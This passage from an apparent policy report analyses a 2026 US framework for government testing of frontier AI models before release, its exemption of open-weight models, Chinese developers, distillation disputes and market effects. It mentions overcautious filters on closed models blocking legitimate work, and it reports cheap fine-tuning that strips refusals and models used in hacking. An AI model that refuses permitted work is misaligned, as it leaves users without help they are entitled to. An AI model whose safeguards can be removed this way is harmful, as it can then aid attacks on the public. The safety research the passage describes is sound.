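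In early 2026, Casper and colleagues still knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, has since done something similar for its first open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which it published in July 2026, describes the company's own evaluations, early testing by four outside organisations, and fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests. It reports that these versions were no more dangerous in hacking or in chemical, biological and nuclear matters than open models already available, but it does not give the scores.

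Further training can add a lot of hacking skill, as GLM-5.3 shows, although OpenAI's results might suggest that fine-tuning adds little. GLM-5.3 owes its gains over GLM-5.2 to later training alone. That training raised the two-hour result on ExploitGym, another test of attack-writing, from 29 to 105, according to Z.ai's figures in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026). Z.ai has far more expertise and computing power than most attackers, and it was improving the model in general as well as at hacking. Still, the room for improvement left in a model seems to vary a great deal, so testers would have to measure it for each model.

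### Safeguards that are harder to remove

Testing safeguards would be more useful if some of them could keep working after the model's weights are published. Researchers have made progress with one approach, leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Fine-tuning can then do less damage because the model has less hidden knowledge to recover.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried filtering knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of the training text. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on unfiltered text. For others, a program first searched each document for suspicious terms. The strictest filter discarded every document containing two or more, which removed about 8% of the main training set. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier,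 which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks but had much less knowledge of the dangerous biology. They also resisted efforts to add that knowledge through fine-tuning, for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training had lasted less than a tenth as long.

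But when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a filtered model with the missing information, as a web search might, the model could use it. They found a partial defence against this, but none of their defences withstood an attack that combined supplied information with fine-tuning. The models were also very small by current standards, and the study did not test whether a much larger model could work out the missing facts itself.

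OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It cut several biology datasets by about half, but the model still did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar closed model without that reduction. This may not conflict with the *Deep Ignorance* result, since those filters aimed to remove the dangerous subject completely, while halving a dataset leaves a model plenty to learn from.

Hacking is a harder case for filtering than biology. Thinking Machines notes that much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific laboratory findings in particular documents. A model that can write and debug software already has most of the skills needed to find flaws in it, and the knowledge that helps an attacker break into a system also helps its owner protect it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit a dangerous skill so closely tied to a useful one.

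Other methods try to make a finished model resist tampering. According to Casper and colleagues, the best have lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning in independent tests, and some also damage the model's general knowledge. Even if a method withstood thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat it, though finding suitable training data could be harder. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes safeguards built into the weights as promising but still at an early stage.

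Developers also have to filter training data before the main training run, long before they have a nearly finished model to submit. If a 30-day test revealed a dangerous skill, the developer couldn't filter it out without training the model again. It could use the result to filter the data for its next model, but its realistic choices for the current one would be to publish it, wait, or offer it only as a service.

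### What an extended framework would have to settle

If officials add open models to the framework, they will have to decide whether to use the same threshold as for closed ones. Tse and colleagues recommend a lower one, because people can modify an open model and no one can control its use, so the same capability is more likely to cause harm. The recommendation is more striking because Z.ai was involved, and a lower threshold would apply to its own models sooner. By contrast, the plan WIRED reported seems to include open models only when they reach the frontier.

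Officials would also have to choose what to compare a model with. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both gave weight to marginal risk, the danger a new model adds beyond that of models people can already download. This is sensible for a single release, but if every new open model can pass by being about as dangerous as the last one, small increases can add up to a large one without any model failing the test. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. Officials would avoid the problem by using a fixed threshold instead of one based on the best models available.

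Testers could score the model as submitted or a version they have fine-tuned for hacking. Testing the fine-tuned version is more informative but much more expensive. OpenAI's study assumed a budget of at least a million dollars in computing time, which a small developer could hardly spend on each release. The government could do the fine-tuning itself, or require it only for models that come close to the threshold without it.

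Modified versions are a bigger problem for a framework designed around developers and releases. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. No government could spend a month testing each one. A government could instead test the original model, allowing generously for later improvement, and test again when the developer makes a major change. Tse and colleagues propose repeating the relevant tests after any material change in the training data, later training, architecture, tools or method of release. GLM-5.3 would have needed new tests under this rule, even though its base model was old.

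If an American company trains Kimi K3 further and publishes the result, officials would have to decide whether the company counts as the developer of a new model. If the company instead keeps its version private and sells access, that version might already meet the August definition as a closed American model, if it is capable enough.

Officials would also need rules about who may hold the weights before publication. Testers who use a model only through the developer's servers cannot fine-tune it freely or examine its internal workings. Tse and colleagues conclude that proper audits of open models require the weights. British and American testers faced such limits with Kimi K3, because Moonshot's hosting arrangements prevented some of their tests.

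But every extra copy could leak. An open-weight developer would lose less in trade secrets from a leak than a closed one, since it plans to publish the weights anyway, but the leak would end the patching period early. If the weights in the invented example leaked on day 10, when defenders had patched only 200 flaws, attackers could look for the other 800. The June order requires protection against insiders and theft while the government has a model, and partners with copies would need similar rules. Thinking Machines suggests that most defenders could use and even fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, while only vetted safety researchers would get access to its internal workings.

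Some proposals would make restricted access permanent. CFG's *can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that developers might one day give the weights of the most advanced models only to verified users. If a company gave its weights only to 500 approved customers, the model would be neither fully closed nor available for anyone to download. It is unclear from what has been reported about the August definition whether the government would ask to test such a model.

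## Could the framework reach Chinese developers, and what else could?

The framework would probably not reach Chinese developers even if it covered open-weight models, because participation is voluntary and they have little reason to take part. American officials can test Chinese models without permission, but usually only after their public release. The US government's stronger measures mostly restrict American companies that use the models, and officials had adopted few of these measures by early December 2026.

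### Why Moonshot would not volunteer

Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios in August that the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". (Qwen is Alibaba's family of models.) The argument behind this remark is that submitting a model is voluntary, so a developer will take part only if it wants Washington's goodwill. On this view, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek would stay away even if the definition included open models, because they need that goodwill much less than OpenAI does.

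Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argued in the Washington Examiner that compulsory testing of open models would push the government towards mandatory licensing, which the June order rejects (*Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke*, 2026).

Hoefer seems right about the incentives. American developers have good reason to stay on good terms with officials, since the Commerce Department showed in June that it could take Anthropic's models offline with a letter. It has no comparable power over Moonshot. Submitting a model would also be risky for a Chinese company. The NSA director decides which models the June order covers, so the company would be giving an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency and would have to explain that to the Chinese government.

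But Chinese developers do want American customers. Some of their new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to a November report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). A developer that hopes to charge American banks might value a clean test result. Z.ai has already let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, so at least one Chinese company accepts testing before release. Chinese developers might therefore cooperate more with a tester other than the NSA. Just Security published a proposal for a neutral international agency whose assessments all governments would accept, and suggested inviting China to help build it.

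The argument from voluntary cooperation also applies only to Chinese developers. Nvidia, Meta and Reflection AI care what Washington thinks of them and would probably submit a model if officials asked. The argument can explain why exempting Kimi K3 makes little difference, but not why Nvidia's Nemotron should be exempt.

Officials could also reach some Chinese technology through American companies. Anysphere, which SpaceX has since bought, built its Cursor coding tool's main model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Composer 2 is proprietary, so a successor at the frontier could meet the reported definition of a covered model even if it were also built on a Chinese model. Officials would then ask SpaceX for the model and would not need Moonshot's consent.

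### Testing without permission

CAISI can test any published model, but attackers can download it as soon as CAISI can. Kimi K3 was a slightly better case because the British and American testers published their preliminary results four days before Moonshot released the weights, though a week after it opened its service.

A team ready to test each major Chinese model on the day its service opened could often repeat this. But the developer would control the length of the warning period, and there would be none if it published the weights at launch. The developer could also block the testers' accounts if it recognised them. The testers could only warn people about the model, because no American agency can delay a release in Beijing.

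### Tools that act on American users

Officials have considered several other ways to limit Chinese models, but Reuters reported on November 20 that they had "stopped short" of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, AsiaOne, 2026). Z.ai, which is on the Entity List, is a partial exception, but the Commerce Department put it there in January 2025, well before the current dispute.

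The table shows the position as of early December 2026. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency.

| Tool | What it would do | Legal basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Require a licence to send a company American goods, software or technology | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Z.ai is on it; officials considered adding other labs in 2025 |
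| Supply-chain rules | Ban or set conditions on the use of Chinese models in the United States | A 2019 executive order under IEEPA | Commerce drafted rules in 2025; colleagues stopped them |
| Liability for hosts | Allow companies to host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | A proposed executive order, probably also under IEEPA | Considered in 2025, not adopted |
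| Security advisory | Discourage companies from using the models | No special power needed, because advice binds nobody | Considered in 2025; none known |
| Procurement ban | Keep the models out of federal systems and contract work | Existing procurement law or a new act of Congress | Recommended by two House chairmen; no government-wide ban known |
| Disclosure rule | Make companies state publicly that they use Chinese models | Unclear | Under discussion in November |

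The Entity List controls what people send to a listed company, so it can hurt a phone maker that needs American chips. Someone who downloads a file from a Chinese developer sends it nothing that needs a licence. Z.ai was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that CAISI ranked highest for hacking. Reporters often describe the list instead as a way to cut Americans off from a Chinese developer's technology. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), for example, says a listing blocks American access without a government licence.

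A listing could still make it harder for Moonshot to buy computing power for its next model, and might deter cautious customers. But there may be little business to interrupt. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

Supply-chain rules would be a better fit, because they can apply to American users directly. Commerce used these powers in 2024 to ban Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates from its maker, so cutting off the updates forced customers to switch. A downloaded model, however, keeps working indefinitely without contact with its developer. Commerce could order Hugging Face to remove Kimi K3 and cloud companies to stop offering it, and most large businesses would comply. But Commerce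 would have no practical way to find a copy on a private server, and no power over one in another country.

IEEPA also has an exception for "information or informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exception to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A company could argue that published weights count as information. The same argument could complicate the sanctions that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July, which would probably also rest on IEEPA.

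Making hosts liable for breaches would have left the decision to companies. But few would have guaranteed the security of a model that nobody fully understands, so the plan might have worked like a ban. It would also have been hard to apply. If an attacker breaks into a company that uses Qwen, investigators may not be able to tell whether the model was at fault. And a company that didn't want the liability could have run the model itself instead of renting it from a host, unless the order covered that too.

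An advisory from the NSA and the national cyber director would be the easiest measure to adopt, but also the easiest for companies to ignore. A disclosure plan would put more pressure on them by requiring firms such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters about the plan, which the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed. It was unclear whether it was gaining support. Officials apparently liked that it would discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing.

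A disclosure rule depends on companies knowing which models they run. An independent developer, not Anysphere, revealed that Composer 2 was based on a Moonshot model. A business that bought a product containing Composer 2 before then could not have disclosed that it relied on Moonshot's model.

Procurement bans have the strongest legal basis, because the government can choose its own suppliers. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment, and it could do the same with Chinese models. The government has not yet been strict about its own use of these models. In September, Reuters reported that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. If a ban covered contractors, a company might drop Chinese models in all its work to avoid running two systems. A ban would not affect anyone who does no business with the government,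 including nearly all criminals.

### The House chairmen's report

Congress has produced the most detailed plan so far. On November 20, two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the House select committee on China, published the results of an investigation that began in April. Their 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, uses Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as examples. The investigation also considered whether American companies must choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

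The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. The House Intelligence Committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think models could be worse, because people can download, adapt and rename a model and build it into other products that don't disclose its origin.

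The comparison is convincing about tracing but weaker about how hard removal would be. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost immediately. Replacing equipment on thousands of rural towers is much harder. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American service providers, which keeps its data separate from the developers.

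Some risks remain when a model is hosted locally, because it keeps the behavior it learned in training. The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. They also report that someone could cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

The report makes 12 recommendations, under headings about building an American alternative, knowing what is running, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit extraction, and working with allies. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they include:

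- an American open-weight AI initiative
- a standard for recording where models come from
- an "AI bill of materials", which is a list of the models and other components in a product
- a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure functions
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

The ban on federal use would allow a narrow set of waivers. The chairmen also want to give developers of American models access to federal computing resources and have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A bill with similar aims, which advanced in Congress in September, would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

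The recommendations are not binding, and they came at an awkward time for the White House. Trump had returned only hours earlier from a warm meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Meanwhile, reports of a relationship between Jensen Huang and an alleged Chinese spy were adding to renewed calls in Washington for a tougher line on China.

Most of these measures address dependence on Chinese technology and would do much less about hacking. The chairmen cite public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days in late September and early October, using a Chinese-made open-source penetration-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is stronger evidence of misuse than the attack on Taiwan's government, where the model is unknown. However, the attacker may have used DeepSeek's paid service instead of downloading the weights. An American procurement ban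 or bill of materials would have made no difference to the attack on the banks. Systematic evaluation might have helped the banks prepare, if testers had shared their findings with them.

### The dispute over distillation

Washington's main accusation against Chinese developers is that they train their models on the outputs of American ones. In February, OpenAI told the House select committee that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Just Security reported that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

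The White House science office addressed the complaint in an April memo, promising to encourage information sharing among developers and help them detect such activity, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who heads the office, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

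The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed accusation on September 8 in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, partly through "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that hide where requests come from. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* described the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by Beijing.

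Some of the agencies' claims seem inconsistent with the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have conflated several versions of DeepSeek's models. They also list OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, but that model is open-weight, so Moonshot would have needed no proxies or false accounts to distill it.

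They also wrote that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Moonshot denies. Fable 5 was publicly available for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 launched (three in June and fifteen in July). Nathan Lambert concluded that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". Both the agencies and Lambert could be right, because Moonshot could have collected a lot of data in 18 days without having time to gain much from it.

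In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters cited an unnamed US official who said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the day after the advisory. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, some of them on Chinese models. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext, but it also offered talks. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said she had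 not read the specific reports, then credited China's progress to self-reliance.

The commerce ministry mostly defended distillation as legitimate and useful, which the agencies also accept. The agencies object to the scale, the use of proxies and the breach of American companies' terms of use. Xinhua's account of the ministry's reply includes no answer about the proxies.

The agencies recommended that American developers watch for suspicious accounts, share information, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. These steps might slow the next Chinese model, but they can't remove any capability from Kimi K3. Altered answers could also mislead honest customers wrongly suspected of distillation.

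A Just Security contributor suggested that companies alleging intellectual property theft should go to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing goods out of the country. But in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* that the commission has no power over digital files sent electronically. That is a serious obstacle because people normally download model weights.

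### What Beijing requires before release

Chinese developers already submit models to the Chinese government before release. According to Just Security, anyone who wants to offer a model to the public in China, including a foreign company, must first show the Cyberspace Administration of China that it meets strict content rules. The country's 2023 interim measures on generative AI are a little narrower, since they require a security assessment for public services that could influence opinion and exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A company that only posted weights might therefore avoid the assessment, but Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek all run public chatbots in China.

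This screening mainly tests what a model will say, so a model could pass it and still be excellent at breaking into networks. But the system shows that developers will accept a review when they need it to reach customers. The Just Security article proposes a similar system for the United States, which would allow models onto the American market only after they pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. That would give Moonshot a commercial reason to cooperate, which the voluntary framework does not. It would also require a new law, and a model that failed would still be available from a Chinese website.

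Beijing may soon add export controls as a second checkpoint. On October 16 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already made public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

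Kimi K3's weights are already public, so the exemption should cover them. A successor's weights would not be public until Moonshot posted them, so the first posting might count as an export that needs a licence. If so, Chinese officials could stop an open-weight model before its release, a power the August framework does not give American officials even over American models.

They may also have commercial or strategic reasons to use that power. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sees early signs that Chinese officials are debating whether to deny foreigners the most advanced models (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). If they did, companies such as DoorDash could keep using the versions they had downloaded but would get no new ones. If China refused to license a strong hacking model, foreign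 criminals and defenders would not get its weights, but China's own security services could still use it.

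## Whom does the exemption help in the market?

The exemption has probably had little effect on which models companies buy. Chinese open-weight models were winning American users before the framework existed, mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Since August, some experts have complained that the exemption favours open-weight developers, above all Chinese ones, because only closed American developers are asked to wait for a review. Smaller companies and makers of open models have the opposite fear, that customers will prefer models the government has tested.

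### What a review costs a closed developer

The main disadvantage of testing is delay, since a developer that gives the government the full 30 days may launch up to a month later. The developer can run its own safety tests during that month, but it may have little other work left to do because officials asked for models as close to release as possible.

CAISI put the overall ability of GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, about six months behind the closed models. If American developers released every frontier model a full month late, customers would see a gap of about five months. That would hurt companies that charge extra for having the best model. But if Chinese developers rely on distilling American models, as the US government alleges, later American releases would slow them down too.

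The limits on staff access could burden a developer heavily or hardly at all. If they apply to its own staff, a company that uses its newest model to write code would lose some of that help during the review.

The framework also creates uncertainty for a company whose model is near the undefined threshold. The company can ask the government whether the model counts, but it can't be sure of its launch date until it gets an answer. Most closed start-ups won't have this problem, because the framework will probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). In practice, the framework burdens a few large companies and spares nearly everyone else, whether their models are open or closed.

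OpenAI experienced something like this before the framework was finished. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that on June 26 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration. The general launch came 13 days later. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

### Do Chinese developers gain?

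Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there was "a huge overlap between the best open-source models and the best Chinese models". A policy that helps open models therefore also helps Chinese ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former Biden adviser, said the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies. Nolan relayed the more general argument that it could help companies catch up with the leaders by reducing the regulatory obstacles they face.

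Any such advantage comes mostly from the review of closed American models, not the exemption of open ones. If the White House had included open models, Moonshot would almost certainly have declined to take part, since the framework is voluntary, and would have launched its next model on the same day. OpenAI would still have spent the same month in review.

The exemption may still help Chinese developers slightly. If the framework covered open models, an American bank could ask why Moonshot hadn't submitted Kimi K3 and might treat the refusal as a warning. Under the exemption, nobody expects Moonshot to submit the model, so the bank can't infer anything from the fact that it hasn't.

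American open-weight developers should benefit more, because they would probably have submitted their models if asked. But the framework covers only state-of-the-art models, and theirs are some way behind. According to Bot Mutiny, the House chairmen who investigated Chinese models found that the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese models. The framework would probably not cover a model in tenth place even without the exemption. For now, Nvidia and Reflection AI gain certainty, because they can set launch dates without asking anyone. The exemption would be worth much more to a company that reached the frontier, but officials were reportedly planning to end it at that point.

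### Could exclusion hurt open-weight developers?

Smaller and open-source labs told Nolan that they feared the framework would entrench closed models that customers see as "government-approved". A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argued that early testing slows closed developers down and makes them give up some confidentiality, but may also help them win government contracts and a place in the trusted networks of critical infrastructure. It said that open models can spread faster without the testing, but don't get the credential that comes with it.

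The fear is plausible. A hospital's purchasing department can't judge for itself whether a model is safe. If it learns that the NSA had access to one model for a month and never examined another, it may choose the first, even though the government has certified neither, because that choice will be easier to defend if something goes wrong.

However, the credential is weak. The government doesn't publish the results of its reviews or a list of the models it has reviewed, so customers hear about a review only if the developer mentions it. Developers have some reason to mention reviews, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has already spoken publicly about one. But the review reportedly assesses hacking skill, so a company learns little from it about whether a model will answer its customers' questions well.

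Customers can also read CAISI's assessments of three Chinese open models, while the framework's reviews of closed American models stay secret. The assessments don't promote the models, but they give cautious buyers some evidence to judge them by. American open-weight developers can arrange outside tests, as Thinking Machines did before releasing its Inkling models.

The trusted-partner stage could give closed developers a more concrete advantage, because the partners come at least partly from their own customer lists. A power company that gets early access to a closed model and builds its defences around the model has a good reason to keep paying for it. An open-weight developer could give partners early access on its own, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but the US government would not help it choose them.

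Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups wrote to Trump in September, warning that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

The complaint is only partly right, because Forlini reports that smaller companies also attended the August 4 meeting. But Gioino, citing Politico, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July. A White House official told Politico that the administration was engaging with "many more" companies than those three. Consulting the companies whose models the government wants to test is reasonable, but it also gave them a chance to influence rules that their smaller rivals may never see.

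Secrecy could also keep companies out of the programme. Semafor reported industry concerns that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review because they knew too little about it. This matters most for a start-up with a closed model near the frontier. If government testing does attract customers, that start-up could miss out on them without having decided against testing. Officials told the companies at the meeting that they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event to promote it later in August.

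### Why companies choose open models

Both complaints assume that government testing influences what customers buy. But Sam Bresnick, the Georgetown researcher, told Gioino that "cost and fine-tunability are the drivers of Chinese AI adoption". A company can download the weights and have its engineers adapt the model to a particular job. He said this is easier for many companies than paying top prices for a closed model they don't need.

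The House chairmen are much more hostile to Chinese models but reached nearly the same conclusion. In its November report, the House Homeland Security Committee attributed adoption of these models to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.

Kimi K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable models, according to Just Security, but the price gap varies a great deal from model to model, as the UK AI Security Institute's costs for its long hacking exercise showed. The chairmen think Chinese prices are low partly because state investment funds and subsidised computing help developers sustain heavy losses. If so, prices could rise when the support ends, but they are unrelated to a month-long review in Washington.

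Closed models can also compete on cost. According to Quartz (2026), DoorDash's AI research lab posted that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, and Anthropic's Fable 5, a closed American one, both beat the older Anthropic models it had used before and cost less.

Usage is harder to measure than price. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading repository of open models over the preceding year, according to the House report as summarised by Bot Mutiny. That figure excludes closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT, so it isn't a share of the whole AI market. Downloads also don't measure use, since a single copy might serve millions of people or sit idle.

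The chairmen's case studies give a better idea of how companies use the models:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).
- DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operation. That puts the total at $125,000 or more, but the true figure could be many times higher.

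Neither company pays a Chinese developer, so the developers' revenue is a poor measure of how widely Americans use their models. Alibaba may gain influence and a better reputation from Airbnb's use of Qwen, but Airbnb pays whoever provides the servers. Any commercial benefit Chinese developers get from the exemption is therefore smaller than one would expect from the usage figures.

Gioino reported that DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and give routine analytics to Chinese open models, which are much cheaper. Bresnick expects more large companies to do the same. If they do, government testing will hardly affect the market for routine work. A company that needs a model to summarise support calls doesn't need the strongest one available, so a month's delay to OpenAI's next flagship would barely affect it. Delays matter more for difficult programming or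 security research, where customers want the best model they can get.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to keep their initial costs down. He was criticizing companies that buy Chinese models. But if he is right, few customers would pay more for a government-tested model, so open-weight developers have little to fear from rivals that offer one.

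### The senators' letter

Five Democratic senators blamed a different government policy for the appeal of Chinese models. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to six senior officials on August 3, the day before the White House meeting. In the letter, published by the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand (2026), they objected to the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable" restrictions on American models, especially to the June 12 directive that led Anthropic to shut off two models and to the limits placed on GPT-5.6 two weeks later. They did not mention the exemption.

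They argued that customers who can't predict whether an American model will stay available will plan around the risk, for example by keeping the model out of important work or adopting a Chinese one as a hedge. The concern is sensible because a customer who has already downloaded an open model can keep using it whatever the US government decides.

The senators offered two pieces of evidence, and neither is strong. One was that the share price of a Chinese lab on the Entity List roughly doubled after the June 12 shutdown. They did not name the lab, but it was presumably Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 four days after the shutdown. Investors may have been reacting to the new model, and in any case a share price reflects investors' expectations rather than what customers have done.

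The senators also cited Hugging Face, which turned to an open Chinese model in July because the filters on closed American models got in the way of its investigation. The developers had set those filters themselves, but the senators suggested that American labs might be overcorrecting because the government's process is opaque. The extra false alarms from Fable 5's new filter are consistent with overcorrection.

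Bresnick agreed with the senators that the administration's "helter-skelter approach" made matters worse, but he considered cost the bigger reason. He also pointed out that China is unpredictable.

The senators asked for a reply within 30 days, including an assessment of whether the government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI could push customers towards Chinese models. They also wanted Congress to write a public testing process into law.

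The framework could ease the problem they described. Customers lose nothing they already depend on when a model launches a month late, but they may have to rebuild whatever they had begun to run on it if it disappears three days after launch, as Fable 5 did. A review before launch could therefore make closed models more dependable if it leads officials to raise objections earlier. But the Commerce Department kept its power to restrict a model after launch, so customers can't count on this.

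### Evidence since August

There is no clear public evidence that the reviews have delayed a release or caused customers to switch. The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On September 2, Altman called the government's voluntary review of the model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI released Astra the next day to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers within days.

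OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests after finding that the model might reach "critical", a hacking threshold in the company's own safety rules, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The model launched 30 days after the August 4 meeting, the length of a full review, but this may be a coincidence. If the government's review ran alongside OpenAI's extra tests, it may have added no delay.

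The best-known American users of Chinese models chose them before the framework existed. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the two House committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere on April 29, five weeks before Trump signed the June order, to ask about their use of Chinese models and the reasons for it.

The lack of evidence since then doesn't rule out a small effect. Large companies can take longer than four months to change suppliers, and they rarely explain their choices in public. Developers that want the government's goodwill also have a reason not to complain about a delay.

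## Do other laws cover the models that the framework leaves out?

Some open-weight models outside the framework are covered by the main AI laws of the European Union, California or New York, but none of these laws requires developers to give a model to a government for testing before release. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it requires developers of the most capable models, open or closed, to test the models themselves. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks. Both state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and probably few open-weight models used that many.

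| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover open weights? | Must anyone test the model before release? | Does a government do the testing? | Could officials enforce it against a Chinese developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models, with fines possible since August 2 | Yes, with a partial exemption that ends at "systemic risk" | Yes, the developer must test models with systemic risk | Not routinely, but the European Commission may evaluate a model | Yes, most easily if the company does business in Europe |
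| California SB 53 | In force | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Only if a large developer's own published rules commit it to testing | No | On paper, but collecting a fine would be hard |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Yes, above 10^26 operations and with a link to New York | As in California | The law does not require it, but a new state centre plans evaluations | As in California |

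### The EU AI Act

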